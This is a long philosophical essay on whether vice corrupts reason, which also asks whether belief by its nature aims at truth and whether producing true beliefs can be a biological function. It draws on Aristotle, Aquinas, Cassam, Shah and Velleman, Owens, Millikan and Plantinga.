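In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle wrote that pleasure and pain corrupt only judgments about what to do. They do not corrupt the judgment that a triangle's angles equal two right angles. He also noted that a clever bad man can work out very accurately how to get what he wants, though what he gets will be a great evil. For example, an embezzler who keeps two sets of accounts has to be more careful with them than an honest bookkeeper.

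In an early work, the *Soliloquies*, Augustine addressed God as one who wished only the pure to know the truth. Near the end of his life he retracted this and admitted that many impure people know many truths. Aquinas raised the retraction as an objection to his own view and conceded most of it. He wrote that some slaves of bodily vice are capable of subtle thought because they have natural talent or a good intellectual training, but that their pleasures keep drawing their attention away, so that their impurity is "a clog on their knowledge".

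Aristotle and Aquinas therefore make slightly different claims. Aristotle's implies that a drunkard's geometry should be as good as anyone's, while Aquinas's implies that whatever the drunkard proves will be sound, but he'll prove less than he would sober. Each claim seems to be true of some drunkards. Neither gives any reason to doubt a theorem because of the character of the person who proved it.

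Aristotle's contrast between beliefs about triangles and beliefs about what to do leaves out many beliefs. Whether smoking causes cancer, for example, is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on anybody's desires. But a tobacco executive has a lot to lose by accepting that it does, and it would be surprising if this never affected his judgment. Aquinas's account of the person who turns away from an unwelcome truth covers this case, which suggests that it is better to distinguish questions where the thinker has something to lose from questions where he does not. Even a question in geometry can be of the first kind, since a mathematician who has announced a famous proof may be the last to notice an error in it.

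### What the wound of ignorance is

Aquinas said very little about what people with the wound of ignorance don't know. Goris (2025), in *Human Nature and Original Sin in Thomas Aquinas*, suggests that they don't know the true ranking of goods. Everyone knows that good is to be pursued, but this principle doesn't settle which things are good or which goods are better than others. A person can accept it and still spend her life pursuing money, sincerely believing that nothing matters more.

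Goris finds some support for this interpretation in what Aquinas wrote about a world without the Fall. If Adam and Eve had not sinned, their children would still have been born ignorant of the sciences and would have had to learn them. But they would have known what to choose and what to avoid, and would have understood general moral principles well enough to act justly. If this is the knowledge people lost, the ignorance caused by the Fall is moral and doesn't explain why people struggle with subjects such as mathematics. Goris admits that the interpretation has "little textual evidence" behind it and hopes only that it is in the spirit of Aquinas. It agrees with Aquinas's remark that sin obscures reason especially in practical matters, and it explains why he could think highly of Aristotle's judgment despite his low opinion of fallen human judgment in general.

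According to Goris, Aquinas also became more pessimistic as he grew older. In an early commentary he mostly treated original sin as the loss of gifts that God had added to human nature, which left that nature to itself but still sound. By the time of the *Summa* he called original sin "some corrupted habit", a disorder in human nature in its present state. Goris adds that in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries most Catholic theologians, including followers of Aquinas, returned to something like the earlier view, so that the gravity of original sin "was left to the Protestants".

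### The Reformed criticism

Reformed Protestants, who follow the tradition of John Calvin, have often accused Aquinas of underestimating how badly sin damaged human reason. Haines collects their criticisms in *Thomas Aquinas on Total Depravity and the Noetic Effects of Sin* ("noetic" means to do with the mind). The American writer Francis Schaeffer said that for Aquinas the will "was fallen, but the intellect was not". The Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd objected that scholastic thinkers believed the Fall had only weakened human nature. K. Scott Oliphint, a more recent critic, says that medieval theologians neglected the "radical effect" of sin on the mind. The critics think Aquinas trusted unaided reason to work out that God exists because he underestimated this damage.

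Haines, a Protestant, replies that they have misread Aquinas. Aquinas held that sin can be in any power the will can move, including the intellect, and that original sin infects the whole soul and so every part of it. Haines compares this to poison in the filling of a pie, which harms anyone who eats a slice. Reformed theologians use "total depravity" to mean that sin has touched every part of human nature, not that every part is as bad as it could be. Haines argues that Aquinas also believed in total depravity in that sense. Calvin wrote that sin had not utterly destroyed the image of God in human beings, although what remained was a "fearful deformity".

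This is decisive against Schaeffer, because nobody who thinks that reason has a wound of ignorance thinks that the intellect escaped the Fall. It's less effective against Oliphint, who objects to Aquinas's view of how deep the damage goes. Damage can affect the whole person and still be slight. Aquinas thought that the natural light of reason is never lost, that the powers of the soul are undiminished, and that the damage is worst in practical matters. A critic who thinks that sin has distorted human reasoning about everything, including whether God exists, has a real disagreement with Aquinas that quoting him can't resolve.

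Haines locates the remaining dispute elsewhere, in whether the original righteousness of Adam and Eve was a gift added to their nature or part of that nature as God created it. The point sounds remote, but it affects how much of the intellect's order to truth could survive the Fall. If a man loses a pair of glasses, his eyes are no worse than they would have been without them. If he loses the lens of an eye, he has lost part of what he sees with. Aquinas called the righteousness a gift, which makes it easier for him to say that the intellect still has everything that belongs to it by nature. (Whether a believer in the Fall should trust human faculties less than other people do is a problem for Plantinga as well.)

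### Calling opponents vicious

The idea that vice makes people morally blind makes it easy to dismiss an opponent in an argument. If a man disagrees with his neighbour about sex or taxes, she can blame his corrupt habits. If he says his habits are fine, she can reply that corrupt people never notice their corruption. He can say the same of her, so the doctrine only helps both of them keep the beliefs they started with.

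According to Aquinas's own theory, a false belief, even a false moral belief, is not by itself evidence of vice. In *Of The Causes Of Sin, In Particular*, he held that nobody sins by being ignorant of something that no amount of study would have taught him, or of something he has no duty to know, such as the theorems of geometry. Ignorance is culpable only when a person could and should have overcome it, and it is worst when he stays ignorant on purpose in order to sin more freely. Aristotle added another innocent explanation. He noted that young people can be excellent mathematicians but are never wise about how to live, because they lack the experience.

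An accuser therefore needs signs of vice that she can establish without knowing whether she is right about the matter in dispute. Suppose the landlord insists that his boiler is safe. A later explosion would show that he was wrong, but careful people are sometimes wrong about boilers. It would be more telling if he had cancelled the inspection when he heard that the inspector was strict, or had demanded much better evidence before putting the same model in his own house. It would also help to know that he distorts the truth in other matters where money is at stake, and that people with the same information and nothing to gain think the boiler is dangerous.

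Moral disputes are harder, because the two sides may disagree about which traits are vices. Aquinas's favourite example is lust. If someone rejects Aquinas's sexual ethics and lives accordingly, a Thomist might cite the way he lives as evidence that lust has blinded him. But his way of life counts as lust only if the Thomist is right about sexual ethics. The charge would need other support, for instance that he refuses to hear opposing arguments or keeps changing his principles to suit whatever he has just done.

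Even traits that everyone agrees about can be hard to identify. LSE's *Intellectual Vice and Self-awareness* observes that what one person calls open-mindedness another calls gullibility, and proposes to tell them apart by their effects, since open-minded people gain more knowledge and gullible people less. This test works well when someone can check the answers later, but not during a dispute, when the two sides disagree about which beliefs would count as knowledge.

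Even if the accuser proves her case, she has shown less than she may think. The landlord's greed is an undercutting defeater for anyone relying on his word, but it is not evidence that the boiler is dangerous. If he produces an engineer's calculation, someone will still have to check it.

The suspicion is probably most useful when people turn it on themselves, since they usually know what they stand to lose by changing their minds. The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a person who suspects that prejudice has influenced her judgments, reflects on whether it has, and corrects for it. The LSE article objects that only someone who already had considerable intellectual virtue could do this, so the people who most need the exercise are the least able to carry it out. A cruder rule, which requires less self-knowledge, is for a person to trust her judgment less wherever the opposite conclusion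 would mean losing something she loves, and to ask someone who would lose nothing by it.

### Vice without a natural end

The British philosopher Quassim Cassam explains intellectual vice without appealing to natural ends, in an account he calls obstructivism. On this account, a trait, attitude or way of thinking is an intellectual vice if it systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge and it is fair to criticise the person for it. Arrogant people, for example, learn less because they don't listen. One of his cases is a journalist who gullibly believed he had obtained Hitler's diaries.

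Cassam judges intellectual vices by their effect on knowledge rather than truth. Oddly, this means he counts dogmatism as a vice even in someone whose lucky upbringing has given him mostly true beliefs, and who is therefore reliable in the ordinary sense. He does so because he thinks beliefs held dogmatically are unjustified and so fall short of knowledge.

The vices Cassam describes need not involve bad motives either. The Gospel Coalition's *Vices of the Mind*, a review of his book of the same name, describes his example of a man who grew up under the indoctrination of the Taliban. The man may not be to blame for his closed mind, but Cassam thinks it still reflects badly on him. This distinction is useful for the German raiders, because Aquinas could only excuse a boy who had no way of knowing better or blame one who did, while Cassam can excuse the boy and still criticise his way of thinking.

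The account also has problems. In *Vice Ontology* (2017), Cassam complains that philosophers who study these vices have no agreed list of them, which makes it too easy to add whatever trait one's opponents have. Dolin (2024), in *Against obstructivism*, argues that obstructing knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a vice. Some vices can show themselves passively without keeping anyone from knowing anything. For example, an incurious man might have talkative friends who tell him everything he would otherwise have had to find out. Some half-formed virtues do obstruct knowledge, although nobody deserves criticism for them. A student just learning to question what she reads may doubt too much of it for a while.

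Dolin thinks a theory based on motives handles both kinds of case better. The incurious man doesn't care enough about the truth, however much of it he learns, and the student does care. Aquinas is closer to this view than to Cassam's, since he held that people are guilty of blindness of mind when they turn away from a truth or neglect it for something they love more. Like obstructivism, though, a theory based on motives doesn't need natural ends. It needs only the claim that people ought to care about the truth, and someone can believe that without thinking that the intellect exists for the sake of truth.

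Vice's harmful effect on reasoning is not evidence that reason is ordered to truth. Greed would distort a landlord's beliefs about his boiler whether the purpose of his intellect was truth, worldly success or nothing at all. Aquinas's view would also explain why the distorted belief is a failure of the landlord's intellect as well as a fault in his character. A philosopher who wants to call it an intellectual failure without relying on Aquinas's theology could try to explain the failure by the nature of belief.

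## Whether belief by its nature aims at truth

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams meant three fairly modest things when he wrote in *Deciding to believe* (1973) that beliefs aim at truth. People assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and to say "I believe it's raining" is a qualified way of claiming that it is raining. The third helps explain why it sounds absurd to say "I believe it's raining, but it isn't", although both halves could be true. It isn't absurd to say "I'm assuming it's raining, but it isn't".

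Later philosophers hoped the phrase described a single feature of belief that would explain why false beliefs are mistakes, why beliefs need evidence, and why people can't believe whatever they like. If there is such a feature, a landlord who has talked himself into thinking his unsafe boiler is safe has made an intellectual mistake simply because his belief is false, whatever his intellect is for.

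### Believing for a reward

Suppose someone offers a woman of ordinary height a million dollars to believe that she is seven feet tall. She would gladly raise her arm for that money, but she can't form the belief just by deciding to. She might manage it indirectly, for example through hypnosis. If the offer were for believing that her front door is red, she could paint the door red and so come to believe it.

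David Hume had also noticed that people can't believe things at will, and *Deciding to Believe Without Self-Deception* contrasts his explanation with Williams's. Hume thought this just happens to be true of people, as it happens to be true that they can't control their hiccups. Williams thought it follows from what a belief is. Someone who could believe things at will would know that she could have formed a given belief whether or not it was true. She could then hardly regard it as a belief, which Williams described as "something purporting to represent the truth".

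This argument has a gap, because someone might form a belief at will and immediately forget how she got it. *Acquiring Beliefs at Will* defends the narrower and more secure claim that nobody can think "I believe this, but nothing that bears on its truth keeps me believing it".

### Supposing, imagining and hoping

Someone who hopes her train is late wants it to be late but doesn't treat it as late. Supposing and imagining are closer to belief, because someone who supposes the train is late does treat it as late, perhaps to work out whether she could still catch it. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) call treating something as true "acceptance", and ask what turns acceptance into belief.

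One obvious way to distinguish belief from imagination is that people act on their beliefs. But in earlier work, David Velleman argued that people also act on what they imagine. A child pretending to be an elephant may drink from a chair that is a pail of water in the game. Velleman thought the child acts directly on the thought "Here is a pail of water", without first working out how an elephant would behave. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reply that people don't act on most of what they imagine, and that when they do, it seems to be because they want to act it out. They think belief's ordinary role is probably enough to distinguish it. Evidence typically produces beliefs, and beliefs give people reasons for further beliefs and for action.

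Shah and Velleman look instead at how people form and abandon the two states. To see what would follow, a detective may suppose that the butler did it, and she can go on supposing it after he produces an alibi. If she believed it, the alibi ought to make her doubt it. A person can also move a thought from one category to the other. Someone who adds up a long column of figures and gets 1,234 may treat the total as a hypothesis while she checks it, then decide to stop checking and believe it. She can decide to believe something in this limited sense, but she can't decide to believe that the total is 3 because she likes that number.

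### Transparency

When a president says that another country is hiding weapons, a listener deciding whether to believe him will ask whether the country is hiding weapons. Shah and Velleman call this feature transparency. The question whether to believe that *p* gives way at once to the question whether *p*, and the answer to the second settles the first. Supposing isn't transparent, since a lawyer can decide to suppose for the sake of argument that her client is guilty without deciding whether he is.

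Transparency concerns what people can treat as relevant when they deliberately make up their minds. It doesn't guarantee that evidence will determine what they believe. A nervous flyer may think it over, conclude that her plane won't crash, and find that she still believes it will. Toribio (2013) points out in *Is There an 'Ought' in Belief?* that people sometimes think only considerations of truth are moving them when something else is. The landlord may sincerely ask himself whether the boiler is safe while the price of a new one sways his answer.

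### A goal or a standard

On the teleological view, believers or their cognitive systems literally pursue truth as a goal. In Toribio's formulation, a person believes that *p* if and only if she accepts *p* with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. This fits a case that *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* describes, in which someone tells himself "it wasn't my fault" to feel better, knowing that it was. He has affirmed that it wasn't his fault but doesn't seem to have judged it so, and a natural explanation is that he affirmed it with the wrong aim.

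Small children have beliefs without having any aims for them, and adults form most perceptual beliefs without trying to. Velleman therefore allowed that the aim of truth could belong to a person's cognitive system, provided that the system was designed to track the truth. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen held that only people literally have this aim. In his view, to believe something in the primary sense is to accept it with the purpose of getting it right. Automatic beliefs count as beliefs because they would, to some degree, serve someone who had that purpose.

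On the normative view, "aim" is a metaphor for the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Nishi Shah holds that this standard is part of the concept of belief, so that anyone who thinks of a state as a belief applies the standard to it. Ralph Wedgwood argued that the standard is part of the essence of belief, because true beliefs are necessarily correct and false ones necessarily incorrect. But a thing can have a feature necessarily without having it essentially. In Kit Fine's example, Socrates is necessarily the only member of the set that contains just Socrates, but belonging to that set is no part of what it is to be Socrates.

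Shah's main argument for the normative view is a dilemma about how closely a belief has to follow the evidence:

- If a state must respond to evidence alone to be a belief, the landlord's wishful opinion about his boiler isn't a belief.
- If it need respond to evidence only to some extent, people should be able to weigh evidence against rewards when they ask themselves what to believe, and they can't.

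Shah's solution is that people apply the standard of correctness only when they use the concept of belief, as they do when they ask "Should I believe this?" At other times, wishes can influence their beliefs unnoticed. Velleman came to agree, and in their joint paper he and Shah combine the two views, holding that a belief must respond at least somewhat to evidence and is correct only if it is true.

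But people can knowingly break most standards. Toribio notes that, on one common view, truth is also the standard for assertion, yet a liar can assert something false and remain perfectly rational. If truth is merely a standard for belief, it is unclear why nobody can knowingly believe something false for a million dollars. This would be easier to explain if truth were belief's goal, since someone who deliberately throws the ball into the stands is not shooting at the goal.

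### Whether truth can be weighed against other aims

The example of the ball comes from Owens (2003), who nevertheless denies in *Does belief have an aim?* that belief has a goal. He compares believing with guessing, which he thinks does aim at truth. The woman of ordinary height can't sincerely guess that she is seven feet tall, any more than she can believe it, because a guess is an attempt to get the answer right.

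However, guessers weigh that aim against their other aims. Suppose a quiz show offers a contestant a million dollars to state the world's population to within ten million. She has no idea, but she should guess, because she is certain to lose if she says nothing. But it would be unreasonable for her to believe her answer, however large the prize. Owens finds it implausible that this is because she cares more about avoiding a false belief than a false guess, since no sane person would care more about avoiding one error in demography than about a chance of a million dollars. He concludes that truth may be the standard of correctness for belief but isn't a goal believers pursue.

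Owens accepts that practical matters affect how much evidence a reasonable person needs, but he argues that people can't use this fact to make themselves believe something. A stamp collector can tell himself that he has checked a stamp for long enough and should now buy it, but a person who tells herself that she has considered a question for long enough may still have no opinion.

Shah and Velleman reply that a guess is an act and a belief is a state, so it isn't surprising that people control them differently. This may account for the stamp collector, but it doesn't explain why the prize has no bearing on what the contestant should believe. Steglich-Petersen replied that people do weigh the aim of belief in other settings, and *Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims* (Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett, 2017) defends Owens against him. People certainly weigh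 the value of finding things out. A man may leave a letter from the hospital unopened because he would rather enjoy his holiday. But Owens's objection is about the stage after he has read it, when the holiday gives him no reason to doubt what it says.

The objection works well if truth is a goal that people have, but it has less force if the goal belongs to their cognitive systems. Something can have a function without weighing it against other goals, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. Velleman's earlier view could therefore survive if the mechanisms that produce beliefs have the function of producing true ones. Ema Sullivan-Bissett has also tried to explain transparency in biological terms.

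### Wishful beliefs

Some beliefs don't seem to aim at truth. In an example from *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, a gravely ill woman sets out to believe she will recover, partly because she thinks positive thinking will help. She pictures herself healthy on some future date and eventually convinces herself, without gaining any new evidence. Her belief seems to aim at recovery, if it aims at anything.

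Someone who holds that belief aims at truth might deny that the patient really believes it. If she believed there was popcorn on the table and found none, she would be astonished, but she might not be astonished to get worse. This may be right about some patients, but others do convince themselves, and probably only a real belief would lift their mood for long. Velleman's account allows for these patients. He held that a fantasy has no tendency to follow the truth, whereas a biased belief would tend towards it if it were not "diverted from truth". Glüer and Wikforss object that this makes the link between belief and evidence too weak, since a state could count as a belief because of what its mechanism was designed to do, however little it responded to evidence.

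*What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* proposes that evidence limits belief without giving it an aim. For example, a patient can't rationally believe that she has already recovered when the evidence clearly shows that she hasn't. Evidence limits her belief much as the law limits someone out for a walk, who keeps within the law but doesn't walk in order to obey it.

This describes the patient's reasons well, but it doesn't explain why she could turn out to be wrong. Suppose her belief gives her three cheerful months and then she dies. It did much of what she wanted, but she was still mistaken about recovering. That verdict doesn't depend on her purposes, which suggests that truth is a standard for her belief even if it was never her goal. (How often people believe what they want to believe is a question for experiments.)

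### Whether a norm of truth gives any guidance

Critics of the normative view, including Glüer and Wikforss in earlier work, object that a norm of truth cannot help anyone decide what to believe. To follow the rule "believe only what is true", a person must first decide what is true. By then she has already formed the belief, so following the rule only means continuing to hold it.

Wedgwood and others plausibly reply that the norm guides people indirectly, through rules about following evidence. Similarly, "Back only winning horses" is poor advice, but it explains why gamblers study past results. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that truth makes a belief correct, though it does more to weaken the claim that people reason by following a norm of truth.

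It is also hard to say what the norm requires. A norm that people ought to believe something if and only if it is true would require them to believe every truth, however trivial. It would even require them to believe truths that would become false if anyone believed them, such as "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". A norm that permits people to believe truths but does not require them to do so avoids most of these problems.

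Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, argues that belief has no special norms. He thinks that when people ought to believe one thing rather than another, the reason is some more general value, such as a moral or personal one. On this view, a landlord ought to be right about his boiler because his tenants could die, but a false belief about the number of bricks in the boiler room might break no norm. Reason is ordered to truth only if a false belief is also a failure, so Papineau's view leaves that thesis without support from the nature of belief.

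### Inference without an aim

Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, attacks the teleological view where it seems safest, in conscious reasoning. He asks his friend Winifred to buy gin for a party. She remembers that it is Sunday and that the local shops don't sell liquor on Sundays, and she infers that she can't buy gin today. Vermaire argues that she isn't aiming at truth when she draws this conclusion:

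1. If someone rationally does one thing in order to achieve another, she does it because she sees it as a means to the other, as a bidder at an auction sees raising his hand as a way to bid.
2. When someone infers that *p*, she doesn't do so because she sees believing *p* as a means to believing the truth.
3. So, when someone infers that *p*, she isn't rationally aiming at truth.

The second premise is the surprising one. To see "I can't buy gin today" as a true thing to believe, Winifred would already have to think that she can't buy gin today. Even if she relied on a general belief that valid arguments lead to truth, she would still have to get from that belief to the view that this particular conclusion is a means to the truth. If she aimed at truth in taking that step, she would need another belief to guide it, and so on without end. So at some point she must take a step that isn't guided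 by an aim at truth.

Some philosophers reject the first premise and say that a reasoner aims at truth if her reasoning is sensitive to it. Vermaire replies that he is disposed to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but drowsiness isn't his aim. This shows that not every disposition is an aim, but the reply isn't conclusive, because a disposition to notice and correct one's own errors looks more like an aim than drowsiness does.

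Vermaire accepts that people aim at truth when they inquire, as when Winifred double-checks that it is Sunday because she wants to get the answer right. He also allows that natural selection or a higher power may have given her judgments an aim that she doesn't have herself. His argument is therefore a problem for Steglich-Petersen but not for Aristotle or Aquinas, who made a claim about the work of the intellect rather than the reasoner's own goals.

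### One goal or two

Owens and Toribio define the aim of belief as only avoiding error, so a person who believed nothing would never fail at it. If we add James's other commandment, to know the truth, belief seems to have two goals, and truth alone can't settle how much each one matters.

Treanor, who thinks there is only one goal, objects to counting beliefs for two reasons. There are infinitely many truths, so a person who memorises an encyclopedia has as many left to learn as before. Some truths also contain more information than others. "It is raining" contains more than "There is precipitation", so if the first is exactly one truth, the second must be less than one.

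Treanor proposes that the goal is to make one's picture of the world resemble the world. He imagines three robots that form beliefs about the summit of a mountain. The first gets everything right except the height, which is a millimetre out. The second gets the shape right but believes that the glaciers are mayonnaise, and the third describes a deflating football. Each has infinitely many true and infinitely many false beliefs, but the first has clearly done best. In Treanor's view, true beliefs increase the resemblance and false ones reduce it, so gaining truth and avoiding error serve a single goal.

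Treanor is convincing about counting but less so about risk. A mapmaker who isn't sure whether a road exists has to draw it or leave a blank. Her only goal is to make the map resemble the land, but she still needs to know how much worse a false road is than a missing one. She could work that out only with a precise measure of resemblance, and Treanor admits that nobody has a good theory of what resemblance is. Even if truth is a single goal, people still have to choose between missing truths and risking errors.

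### Why the aim doesn't make beliefs reliable

If truth is the standard for every belief, the landlord is mistaken about his boiler, and the creatures of Hume's incompetent angel are mistaken about nearly everything. Velleman's earlier view comes closest to guaranteeing some accuracy, since it requires mechanisms designed to track the truth. But a mechanism can be badly designed, and even a well-designed one will go wrong where the evidence is misleading, as it was for the careful astronomers who thought the sun went round the earth. A philosopher could define belief so that only a reliable faculty could produce one, but a sceptic could then ask whether people have any beliefs in that sense.

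Transparency can even make unreliability harder to notice. A woman who wonders whether to believe that she parked on level two will ask herself whether the car is on level two, and she will answer from the same memory as before. To find out how far she can trust her memory, she has to set aside the question about the car and check her record as she would check anyone else's, by comparing where she remembered parking on past occasions with where she found the car.

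## Whether producing true beliefs can be a biological function

A heart that stops pumping has failed to do what it is for, and atheists and Thomists can agree on this. If misremembering which level of a car park a car is on is the same kind of failure, something like Aquinas's idea of a natural end could be kept without his theology. Many philosophers think that natural selection can provide such an end.

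### How selection gives an organ a function

According to the selected-effect account, which Larry Wright proposed in 1973 and Ruth Millikan and others developed, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured its ancestors. The heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is a function. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, and the offspring inherited similar hearts. The pumping of earlier hearts therefore helps to explain why hearts exist today. The thumping doesn't, because an animal with a silent heart that pumped equally well would have left just as many offspring.

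Since function depends on history, a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping. But salt that stays dry isn't defective, because the fact that earlier salt dissolved doesn't explain why salt exists today.

Even a healthy organ may not perform its function. Graham (2011), in *Does Justification Aim at Truth?*, describes surgeons who remove a healthy heart during a long operation and connect it to a machine that keeps it beating. The heart is working normally but pumps no blood, because it is outside the conditions in which earlier hearts pumped it. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish this sense from "usual". Plantinga makes a similar distinction in *Warrant*, using the example of a nuclear disaster that blinds nearly everyone. The few people who can still see would not have defective eyes.

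### Millikan's case for true beliefs

Millikan held that it is a "function of our belief-fixing systems to fix true beliefs". Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Explaining Doxastic Transparency*, makes the same claim, and the reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. Beliefs combine with desires to cause actions.
2. When the beliefs are true, the actions tend to succeed.
3. Successful actions helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce.
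4. So true beliefs help to explain why the mechanisms that produced them spread.
5. So producing true beliefs is a function of those mechanisms.

A thirsty woman who correctly believes that the river is to the north will find water by walking north. False beliefs can help too. A man who avoids a path because he thinks it is haunted may escape a leopard. But his belief helps him only because the leopard happens to live there, whereas true beliefs help people in many different situations for the same reason.

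A common objection is that natural selection favours whatever helps survival and reproduction, so truth can't be the function of anything. Graham replies that this wrongly assumes that a trait has only one function. The tongue, for example, is for both eating and talking. Selection favoured the heart's pumping only because it helped animals to survive, but pumping is still a function of the heart. Perception could likewise help an animal to find food by representing its surroundings accurately, and then helping to find food and representing accurately would both be functions of perception.

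It is harder to say which subjects the function covers, since true beliefs about electrons did not help our ancestors reproduce. Millikan's example of a chameleon suggests an answer. She supposes that its skin has a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. (Real chameleons change colour largely for other reasons.) If someone puts the chameleon on a brown sofa, the mechanism's function is to turn the skin brown, although no ancestor ever sat on a sofa. Similarly, if selection favoured mechanisms that match beliefs to facts of any kind, a false belief about electrons is a biological failure. If it favoured mechanisms that do this only for subjects such as food, predators and other people, a false belief about electrons may not be a biological failure. Graham largely limits his own claim to perception, which is the easier case.

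Millikan's account keeps much of the idea of a natural end. A faculty's function doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and helps explain why the faculty exists, and the faculty can fail to perform it. But the account drops Aquinas's claim that truth is the good of the intellect. Selection favoured true beliefs for their effects, and could have favoured other things as well.

### Functions that are rarely performed

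Millikan used the example of sperm to show that a trait can have a function it hardly ever performs. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, but a man may release a couple of hundred million sperm at once, and usually none of them succeeds. The rare successes explain why sperm exist.

The same could be true of a mechanism that produces beliefs. Suppose a hare believes that a fox is nearby whenever the grass moves, and is right one time in fifty. If the forty-nine needless sprints do it little harm and the fiftieth saves its life, selection may favour the mechanism because of the one true belief. Producing true beliefs about foxes would then be the mechanism's function, although 98 per cent of the beliefs it produced were false.

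Graham thinks perception is more like the heart than like sperm. A heart has to pump all the time, and selection removed the less reliable ones, so the heart's function is to pump reliably. He argues that perception reliably produces true beliefs, that it is plainly an adaptation, and that an animal obviously benefits from representing its surroundings reliably. He concludes that selection favoured perception for its reliability.

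Graham's argument is persuasive in the case of seeing the edge of a cliff. But he assumes that perception is reliable, so his argument gives someone who doubts this no reason to believe it. The benefits of accuracy are less obvious in other cases, and researchers can use formal models of selection to test when accuracy increases fitness.

### The frog and the pellet

A belief can be false only if it has a definite content, and it isn't clear that natural selection can give it one. Frogs snap at small dark things that move past them. In a pond these are often flies, but in a laboratory a frog will also snap at lead pellets. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state of its brain represents a fly, but not if that state represents a small dark moving thing.

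The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't settle which description is correct. Selection depended on how many flies the frog's ancestors ate, and in their ponds that number was the same under either description.

The test that separated pumping from thumping may help. A frog would have eaten well if it had somehow snapped at flies of every size and colour, but it would have starved if it had snapped only at small dark things that weren't food. Millikan answers along these lines by looking at what the systems that use the signal need in order to work, and a frog's stomach needs food. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau similarly holds that a representation has the function of guiding behaviour to suit some condition, and that it is true if that condition obtains. For example, vervet monkeys' alarm call for eagles sends other monkeys into cover. Taking cover suits the presence of an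 eagle, so the call is true only if there is one.

The philosopher Karen Neander looked instead at what the frog's visual system can detect. The system responds to an object's size, shade and movement, whether or not the object is a fly. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly. Millikan's approach leaves some ambiguity too, since "fly", "food" and "something nourishing" all fit the frog's history.

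Human beliefs are usually easier to interpret. Someone who jumps at a coiled rope can say she took it for a snake, and she will calm down when she sees it isn't one. But the frog example shows that whether a state counts as a failure can depend on a theory of content. On Papineau's theory, truth and practical success are closely connected because a belief is true when conditions suit the behaviour it is supposed to guide. It is less clear how the theory applies to a belief about the age of the universe, which may never guide any particular behaviour.

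### Plantinga's account of warrant

Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. His conditions for warrant are properly functioning faculties, a suitable environment and a design plan successfully aimed at truth. A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work, for instance that a resting heart should beat about 55 to 80 times a minute. The more firmly a person holds a belief that meets these conditions, the more warrant it has.

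The conditions are meant to exclude beliefs that are true by accident. Boyce and Plantinga describe an old forest ranger who takes the sound of the chimes outside his kitchen as a sign that the wind is blowing. He has become too deaf to hear them but sometimes hallucinates the sound, and one day he hallucinates it while the wind is blowing. His belief is true, and he has no reason to doubt it, but it isn't knowledge because his hearing has malfunctioned.

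In other cases nothing has malfunctioned. Plantinga borrows from John Locke the example of a professor who has taught the same doctrine for decades and can't accept that a newcomer has refuted it. The professor's mind may be working as it should, using a defence mechanism to protect him from humiliation. But that mechanism isn't aimed at truth, so his belief would have little warrant even if the newcomer were wrong.

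Misleading surroundings can keep a true belief from being knowledge. A woman glances at a clot that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and forms a true belief about the time. Her eyes and mind are working properly and are suited to conditions on earth, but she doesn't know what time it is. Plantinga therefore added the condition that the believer's immediate surroundings must not mislead her. Boyce and Plantinga try out versions of this condition and expect someone to find a counterexample to their latest one.

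A faculty can also be reliable without having the right function. The philosopher William Hasker imagined a man, Geoffrey, whom a random mutation has made blind but able to find his way by sensing magnetic fields. On the selected-effect account, this sense has no function yet, because it has no history of selection. Plantinga suggests in *Warrant* that Geoffrey may have acquired a new design plan by chance. If he hasn't, Plantinga thinks Geoffrey knows where he is only in an extended sense of "know". This seems too strict if Geoffrey has walked to the shops without trouble for twenty years, though by then he would also have ordinary evidence that his sense works.

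Plantinga allows that envy, hate, lust and greed can interfere with the proper function of people's faculties. He thinks original sin is partly a dullness of mind, which keeps people from seeing what is worth loving, and partly a disorder of their affections. This is close to Aquinas's account of vice, and both philosophers would say that an envious man's unfair opinion of his rival shows that something is wrong with his thinking. That is less certain on the selected-effect account. If envy spread because disparaging rivals helped people compete with them, the envious man's mind may be performing one of its functions. It would still have failed to produce a true belief, but the envy itself wouldn't be a malfunction.

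Plantinga's is the modern account closest to Aquinas's. It keeps the ideas that a faculty can have truth as its purpose and that this purpose may come from God, but drops Aquinas's argument that a power can't fail about its proper object.

### Whether function needs a designer

At first, Plantinga leaves open whether design plans need a designer. In *Warrant* he uses "design" as Dennett does, for something that natural selection can produce, and grants that undirected evolution may have given people their design plans. But he later argues that no naturalistic account of proper function succeeds. He concludes that "naturalism in epistemology requires supernaturalism in anthropology", meaning that anyone who explains knowledge by proper function should believe that people have a designer.

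One of Plantinga's arguments is a counterexample to the selected-effect account. A dictator orders scientists to give some of his victims a mutation that leaves them barely able to see and makes seeing painful. His followers then kill the victims who lack the mutation. After several generations the mutation has spread because of its effects, so the selected-effect account seems to imply that the survivors' eyes are working properly when they hurt, which Plantinga thinks is plainly false.

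A naturalist can reply that a biological function need not benefit the animal. Some genes in mice and fruit flies spread by damaging sperm that carry a rival version of the gene, which can make their carriers less fertile. The reply is sound biology, but it confirms that such functions lack the connection to an animal's good that natural ends had for Aristotle.

Appealing to a designer doesn't restore that connection, because designers can want anything. Plantinga imagines beings from Alpha Centauri who redesign human minds for aesthetic purposes, and he accepts that the new design plan would replace the old one. If so, the dictator's scientists could also have given their victims a new design plan, under which eyes are supposed to hurt. To rule this out, Plantinga would need to say that only some designers can set a proper function, or that the designer must be good, as the designer in Aquinas's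 theory is.

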